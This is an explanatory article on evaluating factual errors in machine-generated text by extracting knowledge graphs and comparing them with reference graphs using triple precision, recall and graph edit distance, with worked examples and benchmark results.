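# Measuring factual errors in generated text with extracted knowledge graphs and graph edit distance

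## What the method measures and where it came from

Graph-based factual evaluation measures how many factual errors a machine-written text contains. A program extracts the text's factual claims as a graph, in which people, places and things are points (nodes) and the relations between them are labelled arrows (edges). The program then scores the text by comparing this graph with a second graph of facts that the evaluator takes as true. The most literal comparison is graph edit distance (GED), the lowest total penalty for turning one graph into the other by inserting, deleting and substituting nodes and edges.

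These errors are usually called hallucinations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines them as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Most recent work on the subject concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Breaking their output into separate facts lets an evaluator see which fact caused a bad score.

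### Triples and a worked example

The method compares triples, each of which states one fact as a subject, a relation and an object. *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a knowledge graph as a collection of triples (e1, r, e2), where e1 and e2 come from a set E of entities and r comes from a set R of relations. Its entities and relations are plain text, without types or attached properties, so "born in" and "place of birth" are different relations until a later step treats them as one.

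Suppose a reference records that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, married Pierre Curie and won the Nobel Prize in Physics. A language model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Paris, married Pierre Curie and won the Nobel Prize in Physics." These are the triples from each text:

| Reference graph | Generated graph |
|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) | (Marie Curie, born in, Paris) |
| (Marie Curie, married, Pierre Curie) | (Marie Curie, married, Pierre Curie) |
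| (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) | (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) |

The generated graph comes from the text under evaluation, and the reference graph serves as ground truth. Each has four nodes and three edges, which run from Marie Curie to a city, to Pierre Curie and to the prize.

Precision is the share of generated triples that the reference contains, here 2/3. Recall is the share of reference triples that the generated graph contains, also 2/3. Triple F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, which is also 2/3 here. A short text can have high precision but low recall. For example, a text with only the correct birthplace would contain nothing false and have a precision of 1, but its recall would be 1/3 and its F1 would be 0.5.

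Edit distance instead measures how much editing it takes to turn the generated graph into the reference graph. Here, changing the label "Paris" to "Warsaw" is enough, so if every edit counts as 1, the distance is 1.

### Contradictions, additions and omissions

The Paris triple is a contradiction because it conflicts with the reference. An unsupported addition is a statement the reference does not contain, such as a sentence about Curie's laboratory. An omission is a reference fact that the text leaves out.

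Much of the literature calls contradictions of the source "intrinsic" hallucinations and unsupported additions "extrinsic" ones. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with news summaries. If a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source gives 2019, the hallucination is intrinsic. If a summary adds that China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source does not mention, the hallucination is extrinsic. They note that an extrinsic statement may well be true, and even useful as background.

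The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have not always had quite this meaning. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguishes them by where the material came from. Intrinsic errors misuse terms and concepts from the source document, while extrinsic errors use material from outside it. By that definition, an invented "Paris" might count as extrinsic if the source never mentions the city, even though it contradicts "Warsaw". The word "contradiction" avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the statement and the reference conflict.

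Simply comparing two sets of triples does not separate the kinds of error either. In the Curie example, the Paris triple is extra and the Warsaw triple is missing, which looks like one addition and one omission. To recognise a contradiction, a program has to pair the two triples, for example because they share a subject and a relation. That rule works for birthplaces, since a person has only one, but it would report false contradictions about children. Curie had two daughters, and naming one does not contradict a reference that names the other.

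Whether an omission is an error depends on the task. A summary is meant to leave things out, but a program that converts text into a database should keep every fact.

### What the text is checked against

Closed-domain checking compares a text with a supplied source document, while open-domain checking compares it with facts about the world. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes the same distinction between two kinds of hallucination. For example, a summary contains a closed-domain hallucination if it includes information that was not in the original article. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to any particular input.

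A summary that repeats a mistake in its source newspaper article passes a closed-domain check but fails an open-domain one. Conversely, if the generated text added that Curie also won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the statement would be true, but a closed-domain check against the three facts above would mark it as unsupported. Ji and colleagues call agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with world knowledge "factuality". In open-domain checking, a triple's absence from the reference is weak evidence that it is false, because no database lists every true fact.

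### The measurement from start to finish

*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) describes a system that covers every stage and handles both settings. In the first stage, extraction, a prompted LLM finds the entities in the text, merges different mentions of the same entity ("Marie Curie" and "she"), and lists the relations between entities.

Next, the system builds a reference graph. In the closed-domain setting, it runs the same extractor on the source document. In the open-domain setting, it uses entity linking to match each name in the text to a unique identifier in Wikidata, a large public database of facts, and then retrieves the relations recorded there. Since a source or database usually holds far more than the text mentions, the system keeps only the reference triple closest in meaning to each generated triple.

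Haskins and Adams then compare the graphs using a graph kernel, which measures how similar two graphs are in structure and labels, and scale the result to between 0 and 1. If the similarity falls below a threshold, the system reports a hallucination.

The system uses edit distance only after that. It looks for pairs of triples that agree in two parts and differ in the third, and a simplified edit distance algorithm lists the changes that would repair the text. An LLM then puts those changes into a sentence for the user. In the paper's example, a text gives Rome as the capital of France, and the repair is to remove Rome and add Paris. The algorithm works on edges alone, so for Curie it would remove the edge to Paris and add one to Warsaw. That takes two operations, whereas relabelling a node takes one, so the edit distance depends on which operations the evaluator allows.

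Other systems build a graph from the generated text only. GraphEval extracts triples from that text and passes each one, along with the source document, to a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier trained to predict whether one text supports another. If any triple has a probability above 0.5 of being inconsistent, GraphEval classifies the whole text as inconsistent. This method can find errors, but it can't compute an edit distance without a reference graph. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) introduces a later extension, GraphEval+, that extracts triples from both the source and the generated text. It uses them to find the source triples nearest to each generated one, but still relies on an NLI model for the verdict.

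When researchers report edit distance as a score, they are often evaluating the extractor. In *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Construction*, Ghanem and Cruz (2025) used versions of the Mistral language model to turn short texts into triples, then compared the results with the correct graphs supplied with the datasets. They call a surplus entity or relation a hallucination and a missing one an omission, and they identify both from the minimal sequence of edits. The experiment treats the input text as correct, so a large distance means that the extractor misread it. When applied to a generated biography, the same calculation is meant to reveal errors in the biography itself, but it can't distinguish them from extraction errors.

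### From word overlap to extracted facts

For a long time, the usual way to score a generated text was to count the words it shared with a human-written one. *ROUGE* (2004), a package for evaluating summaries, counts overlapping single words, word sequences and word pairs. BLEU, from machine translation, works similarly. Replacing Warsaw with Paris in the sixteen-word Curie sentence leaves fifteen words unchanged, so the single-word overlap is still about 0.94. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, attribute this weakness to weighting all words equally, so that connecting words count as much as the few words that carry most of the meaning.

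Santos, Mohamed and Zhao presented *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using Document Graphs* at the same 2004 workshop as ROUGE. They turned summaries into graphs of entities and relations and scored them by precision, recall and F1. Their ranking of ten summarisation programs almost matched a ranking based on shared sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But they wanted to measure how much of the right content a summary contained, not to detect false statements. Their graphs had only two relations, "isa" and "related to", so a summary saying that Marie Curie divorced Pierre Curie would have produced much the same graph as one saying that she married him.

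Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, used extraction to measure factual errors. They trained neural networks to write reports of basketball games from tables of statistics, using about 4,900 professionally written reports, each paired with an average of 628 table entries. The generated reports were fluent but often wrong. In one, the Houston Rockets out-rebounded the Rockets, 49 to 49. To count such errors, they trained a second model to pair each team or player in a sentence with each number in it and predict what the number stood for, so that "Miami Heat" and "95" became a record of points scored. They then checked whether each record appeared in the table.

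Between 47% and 71% of the records extracted from the neural systems' reports were in the table, depending on the system, compared with about 92% for the human-written reports. A simple template, which filled names and numbers into fixed sentences, reached 99%. The template also had the lowest BLEU score, 6.9 against 14.5 for the best neural system, so a developer who relied on BLEU would have rejected the most accurate system.

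Wiseman and colleagues also asked people to count the supported and contradicted facts in individual sentences. The system with the lowest extracted precision had the most contradictions, 2.31 per sentence, against 0.70 for the human-written reports. The two measures did not fully agree, because the neural system with the fewest contradictions came second on extracted precision. The extractor was a little over 90% accurate on unseen data, so some of the 8% of records that failed the check in the human-written reports were probably extraction errors. It also found only about 60% of the relations it should have, and the score does not count wrong numbers that it missed.

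In *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019) moved the idea from basketball tables, which come with a ready-made list of relations, to Wikipedia articles. They trained extractors on Wikipedia text automatically labelled with Wikidata facts, used them to extract triples from a reference summary and a generated one, and compared the results. They counted only generated facts that could be confirmed or refuted from the reference. If the reference gives Brad Pitt's birth year as 1963 and the generated text gives 1961, their score is 0, while single-word ROUGE is 0.83.

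Goodrich and colleagues tested the same point at scale by swapping dates, places and people in the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, so that, for example, Barack Obama was born in Chicago and married in Honolulu. The corrupted texts still scored 97 out of 100 on single-word ROUGE. Scores from the trained extractors fell to between 47 and 65, which was still too high but much closer to the expected value of 31. But scores from OpenIE, an older tool that takes the wording of each relation straight from the sentence, fell only to 87. The researchers note that such a tool produces different triples for "Person was born in that town" and "That town is the birthplace of Person", which makes its output hard to compare. Their best extractor-based score also followed human ratings slightly more closely than ROUGE did.

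Trained extractors of this kind were limited to the relations in their training data. Sansford and colleagues describe how the separate stages of extraction gradually merged into single systems, some of which still required the user to list the possible relations in advance. Their own extractor is Claude 2, a general-purpose LLM, prompted with a few worked examples. In 2025, Haskins and Adams called LLMs "the standard tool" for building graphs in hallucination detection.

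Researchers continued to use ROUGE, which measures word overlap, to decide which answers were wrong when they tested hallucination detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE with human judgements of factual correctness in question answering and finds it severely misaligned. One detector's measured performance dropped by 45.9% when an LLM judge that agreed better with people replaced ROUGE.

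### Edit distance before text evaluation

Graph edit distance has a separate, older history in pattern recognition. Sanfeliu and Fu (1983), in *A distance measure between attributed relational graphs for pattern recognition*, represented handwritten lower-case letters as graphs in order to recognise them. They measured the smallest number of modifications needed to turn a letter's graph into a reference graph, where each modification inserted, deleted or relabelled a node or an edge. They also added a term for recognising each node, so the distance reflected doubt about what a node was as well as differences in structure.

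In the survey *Graph Matching*, Bunke explains why an inexact measure was necessary. Noise affects real objects, so two images of the same thing may give graphs that do not quite match. Edit distance tolerates such differences and assigns each edit a cost, which is usually lower for more likely edits. Bunke adds that anyone who applies the method to a new task has to choose a suitable graph representation and then set the costs using knowledge of the subject. With generated text, the extractor largely determines the representation, but the evaluator still has to decide whether a wrong birthplace should have the same edit cost as a missing one.

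## Turning a text into a graph

An evaluator can compare only the facts that the extractor has put into the graph. To see how a text becomes a graph, consider a short paragraph in which every statement is true:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She married the physicist Pierre Curie in 1895. In 1903 Madame Curie and her husband shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel.

Sansford and colleagues divide extraction into three stages: entity detection, coreference resolution and relation extraction. Many systems then merge duplicate names, and some link each name to a database entry.

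| Step | Output for the paragraph | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Entity detection | Marie Curie, Warsaw, She, physicist, Pierre Curie, 1895, 1903, Madame Curie, her husband, Nobel Prize in Physics, Henri Becquerel | "Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel" becomes a single entity |
| Coreference resolution | "She" is Marie Curie; "her husband" is Pierre Curie | "She" stays in the graph as a separate node |
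| Relation extraction | (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), (Marie Curie, married, Pierre Curie), (Madame Curie, shared, Nobel Prize in Physics) and others | The triple runs backwards: (Warsaw, born in, Marie Curie) |
| Merging | "Madame Curie" and "Marie Curie" become one node | Marie Curie and Pierre Curie become one node |
| Entity linking | Marie Curie receives her Wikidata identifier, Q7186 | Warsaw receives the identifier of the town in Indiana |

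### What goes wrong at each step

Entity detection finds the people, places, dates and things that will become nodes. OpenIE, an older tool that takes relations directly from a sentence's wording, often gets the boundaries of these entities wrong. Mo, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *KGGen* that most of OpenIE's nodes were long, incoherent phrases. OpenIE also produced nodes such as "it" and "are", which were often among the best-connected in the graph because the words are common.

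When an extractor misses an entity, it can also miss several facts that involve it. KGGen, built by Mo and colleagues, asks an LLM to list the entities and then, in a second call, to give the relations between them. They found that two calls kept the names more consistent than one. But if the list leaves out Warsaw, the graph may also leave out Curie's birthplace. In *SocraticKG*, Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2026) call this kind of design a bottleneck because it can exclude relations that don't fit the initial list of entities.

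Coreference resolution identifies which expressions refer to the same thing. Without it, the Curie graph would show Pierre Curie married to "She", a separate node from the woman born in Warsaw. Choi and colleagues instruct their model to replace pronouns with names and to discard any triple that still contains an ambiguous pronoun. This keeps meaningless nodes out of the graph, but it also loses any fact whose pronoun the model can't resolve.

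In relation extraction, a triple can contain the right entities and still be false. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which describes a research assistant that builds a graph as it reads, gives an example about media in the Middle East and North Africa. The extractor recorded that misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people worsens legal barriers for transgender people, which reversed cause and effect.

An LLM may also add facts from memory. *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text* (Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's birth in Ulm and his work on relativity. A model might produce (Albert Einstein, nationality, Swiss), which is true but not stated in the sentence. This makes the text harder to evaluate, because the graph no longer represents only what is in the text.

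Merging matters most when facts come from passages that use different names for the same thing. KGGen gives an LLM the full list of entities and asks for one group of names with the same meaning. A second call accepts or rejects the group, and the process repeats until several attempts in a row fail. The program then checks the remaining names in batches against the existing groups. It handles relations the same way. One graph contained "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses", which Mo and colleagues wanted to treat as equivalent.

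According to the KGGen paper, the program still merges too much in some places and too little in others. For fact-checking, merging too much is probably the more dangerous mistake. If the program merged the Nobel Prizes in Physics and Chemistry, a text that named the wrong prize would produce the same graph as a correct one.

Entity linking goes further than merging by tying a name to an identifier that other graphs also use. Checking a text against Wikidata requires this step, but it is often unnecessary when the same extractor processes both the text and its source. Tiwari and colleagues list the lack of entity linking as a limitation of their system.

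### The GraphEval prompt

GraphEval performs the first three steps with a single call to Claude 2. Sansford and colleagues, who published the full prompt, ask the model to find all entities, which they describe as "akin to Wikipedia nodes". The model must then remove duplicates, keeping the most specific version of each entity, and identify the relations. It returns a list of triples in Python code.

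Five tips follow:

- Include all the information in the text.
- Put exactly three strings in each triple, none of them empty.
- Keep related information together in one triple, since splitting it up could alter what it says.
- Match all brackets and quotation marks.
- Read each triple as a sentence, and discard it if it makes no sense.

The first and last tips can conflict when a fact doesn't fit well into three strings, because it has to be either included or discarded. Sansford and colleagues accept that this step may lose some information.

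The prompt also contains four worked examples. One introduces Amanda Jackson and continues, "She was a basketball player for the U.S. women's team." The sample output attaches her occupation and team to "Amanda Jackson", which shows the model how to resolve the pronoun.

Another example shows the rule against splitting. Its input is "Italy had 3.6x times more cases of coronavirus than China", and its output is a single triple:

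(Italy, had 3.6x times more cases of coronavirus than, China)

Suppose the model had instead split the comparison into (Italy, had more cases than, China) and (Italy, had, 3.6x times more cases). If the true ratio were 2, the first triple would still be correct, and the second would omit the country Italy is compared with. Keeping the comparison in one triple makes the number checkable. By the same rule, the Curie wedding should become (Marie Curie, married in 1895, Pierre Curie).

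Long relations suit GraphEval because it passes each triple to an NLI model, which can process it as a sentence. They are less suitable for comparing graphs, because another graph is unlikely to contain a relation called "had 3.6x times more cases of coronavirus than", even if it records the same numbers.

One alternative is to add a node for the event or measurement itself. The Curie marriage would become a node with three edges, to Marie, Pierre and 1895. A wrong year would then affect only one edge. But a single statement then takes up several edges, so omitting it can count as several edits.

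Sansford and colleagues ran Claude 2 at its default temperature of 1, at which the model chooses its words partly at random. It can therefore produce different graphs from the same text on different runs. Many later experiments set the temperature to 0 to reduce this variation.

### Fixed lists of relations and free text

GraphEval lets the model word relations freely. Other extractors have to choose each relation from a fixed list, which makes two graphs easier to compare because both label a marriage "spouse" rather than "married", "wed" or "is husband of".

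Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *GENRES*, show the difference with a sentence about Marie Curie winning the Nobel Prize in Physics for her work on radioactivity with her husband, Pierre. When they gave the model the two names and a list of relations, it returned "spouse". When they gave it lists of relations and entity types but no names, it found three triples, including (Marie Curie, work on, Physics). With no lists, it found seven, including (Marie Curie, worked on, radioactivity), which is closer to the sentence, but it also listed the marriage twice, once with each spouse as the subject.

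Jiang and colleagues then tested all three approaches with GPT-3.5 on news text. Free extraction scored an F1 of 0.0 out of 100 when its triples had to match the human-made ones exactly, but an automatic fact-checker judged that the text supported 84.0% of them, compared with 84.1% of the human-made triples. Giving the model lists of relations and entity types raised exact-match F1 only to 6.5 and lowered the supported share to 33.7%. They conclude that a fixed list can lead a model to invent triples that fit the list. However, the same version of GPT-3.5 extracted and checked the triples, so it may have overlooked some of its own mistakes.

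A fixed list of relations also can't represent facts that its designers didn't anticipate. Tiwari and colleagues found this when they tested their extractor on Text2KGBench, which provides sentences with matching triples and a list of permitted relations. Some sentences about space expressed relations missing from the list, so the benchmark counted otherwise valid triples for them as hallucinations.

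*A Unified Benchmark for Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction Methods* (2026) compares graphs that two extractors built from the same texts. GT2KG maps relations to a predefined dictionary, while KGGen uses free-form relation labels. KGGen produced substantially more entities and triples, but both extractors' graphs contained errors.

### Trained extractors and prompted models

A trained extractor learns from texts paired with their triples. REBEL (Huguet Cabot and Navigli, 2021), a well-known example, is a language model that reads a passage and writes triples directly, using relation names learned from Wikidata. The survey *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026) notes that older systems with a separate component for each step need labelled data and considerable engineering for each new subject. A prompted LLM can instead handle entities and relations together,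 following instructions in ordinary language.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) warns that small changes in a prompt's wording can substantially alter the accuracy and consistency of the extracted relations.

Tiwari and colleagues roughly compared training with prompting on the same small model, Llama 3 8B. After training on Text2KGBench examples, the model reached an average F1 of 0.66 on one half of the benchmark and 0.50 on the other with a simple prompt. Without that training, it reached 0.42 and 0.29 with a more elaborate prompt that described the permitted relations. Training probably helped partly by teaching the model the benchmark's exact labels, which this F1 requires. The prompts also differed, so the gap isn't due to training alone.

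Their full system combines three prompts with a filter that checks for evidence in the text, and it scored 0.69 and 0.54. *Text2KGBench-LettrIA* (Plu, Escobar and colleagues, 2025) reports quality problems in the benchmark's data, so some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark itself.

### The irradiated-materials benchmark

*Extracting Ontology-Compliant Knowledge from Scientific Text Describing Irradiated Materials* (Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues, 2026) used edit distance to test how well LLMs turn scientific prose into graphs. The passages come from five papers about atomic-scale defects in materials for fusion reactors. Each graph had to follow an ontology, a formal description of the permitted kinds of entity and relation. The ontology uses intermediate nodes for measurements so that each value stays attached to the right material, defect and method.

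The researchers collected 111 relevant passages and 15 irrelevant ones, from which a model should extract nothing. An LLM drafted the correct graphs, and a team of five domain experts and three researchers checked and edited them. The team set aside 15 of the 126 passages as examples for the prompts and kept the other 111 for testing.

They tested six openly available models in 168 configurations, which produced 18,648 graphs. The configurations varied five things:

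- whether the instructions were simple or detailed
- whether the ontology appeared in Turtle (a standard format for triples), in BAML (a compact language for defining data types) or as a plain list of names
- whether the prompt listed known entities, such as particular materials
- whether it included the 15 worked examples ("few-shot") or none ("zero-shot")
- whether a program cleaned up the output afterwards, for example by merging duplicate nodes and matching names to known entities.

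The normalised edit distance is the edit distance divided by the cost of deleting the model's graph and building the correct one from nothing, so 0 means the graphs are identical and 1 means they have nothing in common. In one example, a sentence gives the binding energies of oxygen, nitrogen and carbon. The graph from Llama 3.3 lacked one property (an edge) and its value (a node), so the edit distance before normalisation was 2.

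The table shows each model's best result, as the percentage of passages within a normalised distance of 0.1 or 0.2.

| Model | Zero-shot, 0.1 | Few-shot, 0.1 | Zero-shot, 0.2 | Few-shot, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.6 | 45.9 | 25.2 | 64.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.6 | 42.3 | 34.2 | 67.6 |
| Mistral Large | 12.6 | 41.4 | 36.0 | 63.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.3 | 36.0 | 32.4 | 51.4 |
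| gpt-oss-20b | 13.5 | 35.1 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 8.1 | 27.9 | 13.5 | 46.8 |

The best few-shot configuration therefore came within 0.1 of the correct graph on 51 of the 111 passages, and the best zero-shot one on 17. A program that never extracted anything would get 14 right, or 12.6%, because 14 of the test passages were irrelevant. Both gpt-oss models got that same score in every zero-shot configuration that used Turtle, at both thresholds.

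Worked examples helped most consistently, with statistically significant improvements at every threshold compared, from 0.1 to 0.5. The clean-up program made a significant difference only in zero-shot configurations at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2. The format of the ontology mattered a great deal for some models. With simple instructions, worked examples, clean-up and no list of known entities, gpt-oss-20b scored 9.0% at the 0.1 threshold using Turtle and 35.1% using BAML.

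Two labels matched only if they were identical. Sbodio and colleagues point out that this strict scoring penalises synonyms and approximate values. It also penalises correct additions, as when a model works out the simulation method from the name of the software. A human reader might therefore accept more of the graphs than these percentages suggest. But an LLM drafted the correct graphs, so their wording may be closer to a model's than if experts had written them from scratch.

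### Unsupported and missing facts

LLM extractors do much better when researchers check only whether the text supports each triple. *A Tale of Two Graphs* reports that 2.4% of 6,014 checked triples were faulty. In 1.48% of all triples, the relation was connected with the evidence but not directly stated in it. Another 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted the meaning or direction of a relation. The check covered only extracted triples, so it doesn't show how many facts the extractor missed.

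Different errors in extracted triples need different repairs. For example, deleting a triple whose subject and object are swapped removes a false statement but also loses a fact that the text contained. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Knowledge Graph Refiners*, used human evaluation to sort extraction errors into types, then trained an LLM on examples of those types. Their system, GraphRefine, deletes, edits or rewrites faulty triples in a draft graph. It improved graphs more than methods that only delete triples.

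Mo and colleagues designed the MINE benchmark to measure missing facts. It contains 100 LLM-written articles of about 1,000 words each, and the researchers checked 15 facts from each article by hand. For each fact, a program finds the nodes in the extracted graph that are closest to it in meaning and collects everything within two relations of them. An LLM then decides whether the fact follows from that part of the graph alone. The score is the percentage of facts that do.

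KGGen scored 66% on average on MINE, compared with 48% for Microsoft's GraphRAG and 30% for OpenIE. MINE does not penalize false triples, so a graph that contains all 15 facts and many errors could still score 100%.

Choi and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4, KGGen kept 69.1% of the facts, while extracting triples directly with a single prompt kept 86.8%. Both methods merged duplicate names in the same way, so KGGen's lower score probably comes from listing the entities first.

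The paper's own method, SocraticKG, kept 96.3%. It first has the LLM write questions and answers about the text, covering who, what, when, where, why and how, and then extracts triples from each pair. This helps preserve information by bringing out links that the text leaves implicit, but an evaluator would need to check that these links don't go beyond what the text claims.

Extractors can also disagree about which facts to record. *Exploring LLM To Extract Knowledge Graph From Academic Abstracts* (Yamamoto, Kabal and colleagues, 2025) tested three LLM-based extractors, one of them with two models, on three computer science abstracts. The triples were compared by hand with a reference, and any wording with the same meaning was accepted. Even so, F1 ranged from 0.11 to 0.57. Of the 15 reference triples for one abstract, only one was found by all four set-ups, and three were found by none.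 The sample is tiny, but it suggests that two extractors can produce quite different graphs from the same text.

### Results for newer models

Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, tested the March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four open models on 52 full research papers from five disciplines. They asked the models for records rather than triples. Some records had one field besides the paper's number, such as the country or the statistical method. Others combined several fields, such as two variables, the method that related them, the conditions and the size of the effect.

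Across the five models, average F1 was about 65 out of 100 for single fields and about 43 for combinations. GPT-5.4 showed a similar drop, from about 70 to 45, when given all the papers from one research field in a single prompt. Given one paper at a time, it scored 51.9 on combinations involving variables and methods, but the much smaller Gemma 4 31B scored 56.6.

Part of the drop came from differences in detail, such as "children" in place of "children aged 5–18 years". For records that combined a study's population with its location or sample size, average F1 rose from 20.7 under exact matching to 71.3 when answers could be more or less detailed than the reference. For records about variables and methods, it rose only from 35.8 to 47.2, so most of those errors were more serious than a difference in detail.

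An LLM did the matching, and it agreed with human judges on 85% of the sampled cases where the humans agreed with each other. One person prepared all the correct answers, so the absolute scores are less certain than the gap between the scores for single fields and those for combinations.

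## Where the reference graph comes from

The reference graph determines which statements count as errors, so the meaning of "ground truth" depends on where the graph comes from. It can be taken from a public knowledge base, extracted from a source document, or compiled by experts. If the text was generated from a graph, that input graph can serve as the reference.

### Public knowledge bases

When Wikidata is the reference, ground truth is whatever volunteers and automated programs have entered. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) report that Wikidata contains 113 million entities and 1.62 billion assertions, but scholarly articles make up 38% of it and people 10%. The researchers compared Wikidata with GPTKB v1.5, about 100 million facts that four of them had helped to collect by repeatedly questioning GPT-4.1. Achievements feature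 much more heavily in GPTKB, through relations such as "notable work" and "notable for". A generated biography may therefore contain many statements of a kind that Wikidata seldom records.

Some Wikidata entries are also wrong. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tests language models with factual questions, reports an audit of 557 questions based on Wikidata, mostly about obscure subjects. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of one medical college in Pakistan, while Wikipedia gives 2017. Wikidata also credited Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to a bronze foundry, so a text naming the right sculptor would have contradicted the reference. In other cases, such as a cape in Crimea, Wikidata gave one answer to a politically disputed question.

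### Source documents

For a summary, the evaluator usually extracts the reference graph from the source article. A statement then counts as true if the article contains it and the extractor finds it. A human-written summary can replace the article, but its graph will be smaller because the writer leaves out most of the source. A generated summary might then include a correct detail that the reference lacks.

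One advantage of this approach is that the same extractor can build both graphs. Haskins and Adams give their LLM both texts in one prompt and tell it to use the same names for the same things. This prevents mismatches in wording, but a model that sees both texts might hide a real difference between them.

### Expert-curated graphs

In medicine, evaluators can use graphs based on professional vocabularies. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the established knowledge in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) as ground truth. UMLS combines more than 200 biomedical vocabularies and contains over 23 million relationships among 3.4 million concepts. It gives synonyms a shared identifier, so a program can match "haemoptysis" in a text to "Hemoptysis" in the graph.

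Experts can also prepare a graph for each passage, as Sbodio and colleagues did for research on irradiated materials. That works for testing an extractor on 126 passages, but checking every new text this way would take too much labour.

### Input graphs

Some programs turn a graph into text. *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning* (Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent, 2025) presents a way to score that text. The text should express everything in the graph and nothing else, so omissions and additions are both errors.

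In their example, a graph gives the astronaut Alan Bean's date of birth, birthplace and university degree. These are the scores for three texts:

| Content of the text | Precision | Recall | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 1/1 | 1/3 | 2 omissions |
| Birthplace and the Apollo 12 mission | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 addition, 2 omissions |
| Date of birth, birthplace and degree | 3/3 | 3/3 | None |

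Bean really did fly on Apollo 12. The second text still loses precision for mentioning it, because the input graph doesn't.

An earlier method by Dušek and Kasner counted omissions by using an NLI model to check whether the text expressed each fact in the graph. It checked for additions by comparing the whole text with the whole graph, so it could detect them but not count them. Soto Martinez and colleagues instead trained an NLI model to estimate precision (how far the graph supports the text) and recall (how far the text supports the graph) without extracting a graph from the text.

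The training data comes from WebNLG, a collection of graphs with matching texts. Each training example pairs a text with a graph other than its original. If the original graph *g* and the new graph *g′* share *o* triples, precision is *o*/|*g*| and recall is *o*/|*g′*|, where |*g*| is the number of triples in *g*. For example, "Alice is an American writer" expresses two facts. Paired with a graph that contains only her occupation, the sentence has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. With machine translation, this method produced 1.77 million examples in six languages.

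The researchers then asked people to rate 50 pairs in each of four languages. The model's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.68 for precision and 0.63 for recall in English, but only 0.38 and 0.30 in Maltese. The researchers had chosen pairs that covered the range of their model's scores evenly, which probably made the correlations higher than for ordinary output, where most texts may be of similar quality.

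### Selecting the relevant facts

An input graph can be used whole as the reference, but a knowledge base contains far more facts than most texts should mention. Suppose the reference contains 100 facts about Marie Curie, and a short text states three of them correctly. Compared with all 100, the text has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.03, so its F1 is about 0.06. Turning its graph into the reference graph would take at least 97 edge insertions. A text with no mistakes would therefore score as if it were almost entirely wrong.

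To avoid this, Haskins and Adams keep only the reference triple closest in meaning to each generated one. To measure closeness, their program writes each triple as a short sentence, uses a language model to turn the sentence into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and compares the embeddings. Two generated triples can have the same closest reference triple, so the selected reference can be smaller than the generated graph but never larger.

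With this selection, the three-fact text about Curie gets a perfect score. It would get the same score even if its writer had been asked for a full biography and had left out both Nobel Prizes. No generated triple would select the prizes, so the program would drop them from the reference before the comparison, and the score would not reflect the omission.

The nearest triple may also be about something else. If the text correctly says that Curie directed a laboratory and the reference lacks that fact, the program might select a triple about where she studied. The comparison would then show a difference even though the two statements don't conflict. If the program required a minimum similarity for a match, it could leave such a statement unmatched.

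Zhou and colleagues select paths rather than single triples. Their system, FAITH, finds the two entities of each medical claim in UMLS and takes the shortest path of relations between them. Searching every path would take too long, and they consider the shortest one the most direct evidence. FAITH then compares the relations along the path with the relation in the claim, since a drug can be connected to a disease as a treatment ("indication") or as something to avoid ("contraindication"). The search starts from the claims in the text, so FAITH can't detect omissions either.

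An evaluator can avoid that problem by selecting facts according to the task instead of the generated text. For *MultiHal*, Lavrinovics, Hose and colleagues (2025) started with over 31,000 questions from existing benchmarks. They searched Wikidata for paths of up to two relations between an entity in the question and one in the correct answer, which produced 140,000 paths. They then used GPT-4o mini to select at most ten paths per question and rate their relevance from 1 to 5. They kept only paths rated 4 or 5, which left 25,905 paths for 7,095 questions, fewer than a quarter of the original set.

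Lavrinovics and colleagues gave the paths to LLMs to help them answer, but the same paths could serve as a reference graph. An answer that left out the required fact would then have lower recall, because the choice of paths would not depend on what the answer said.

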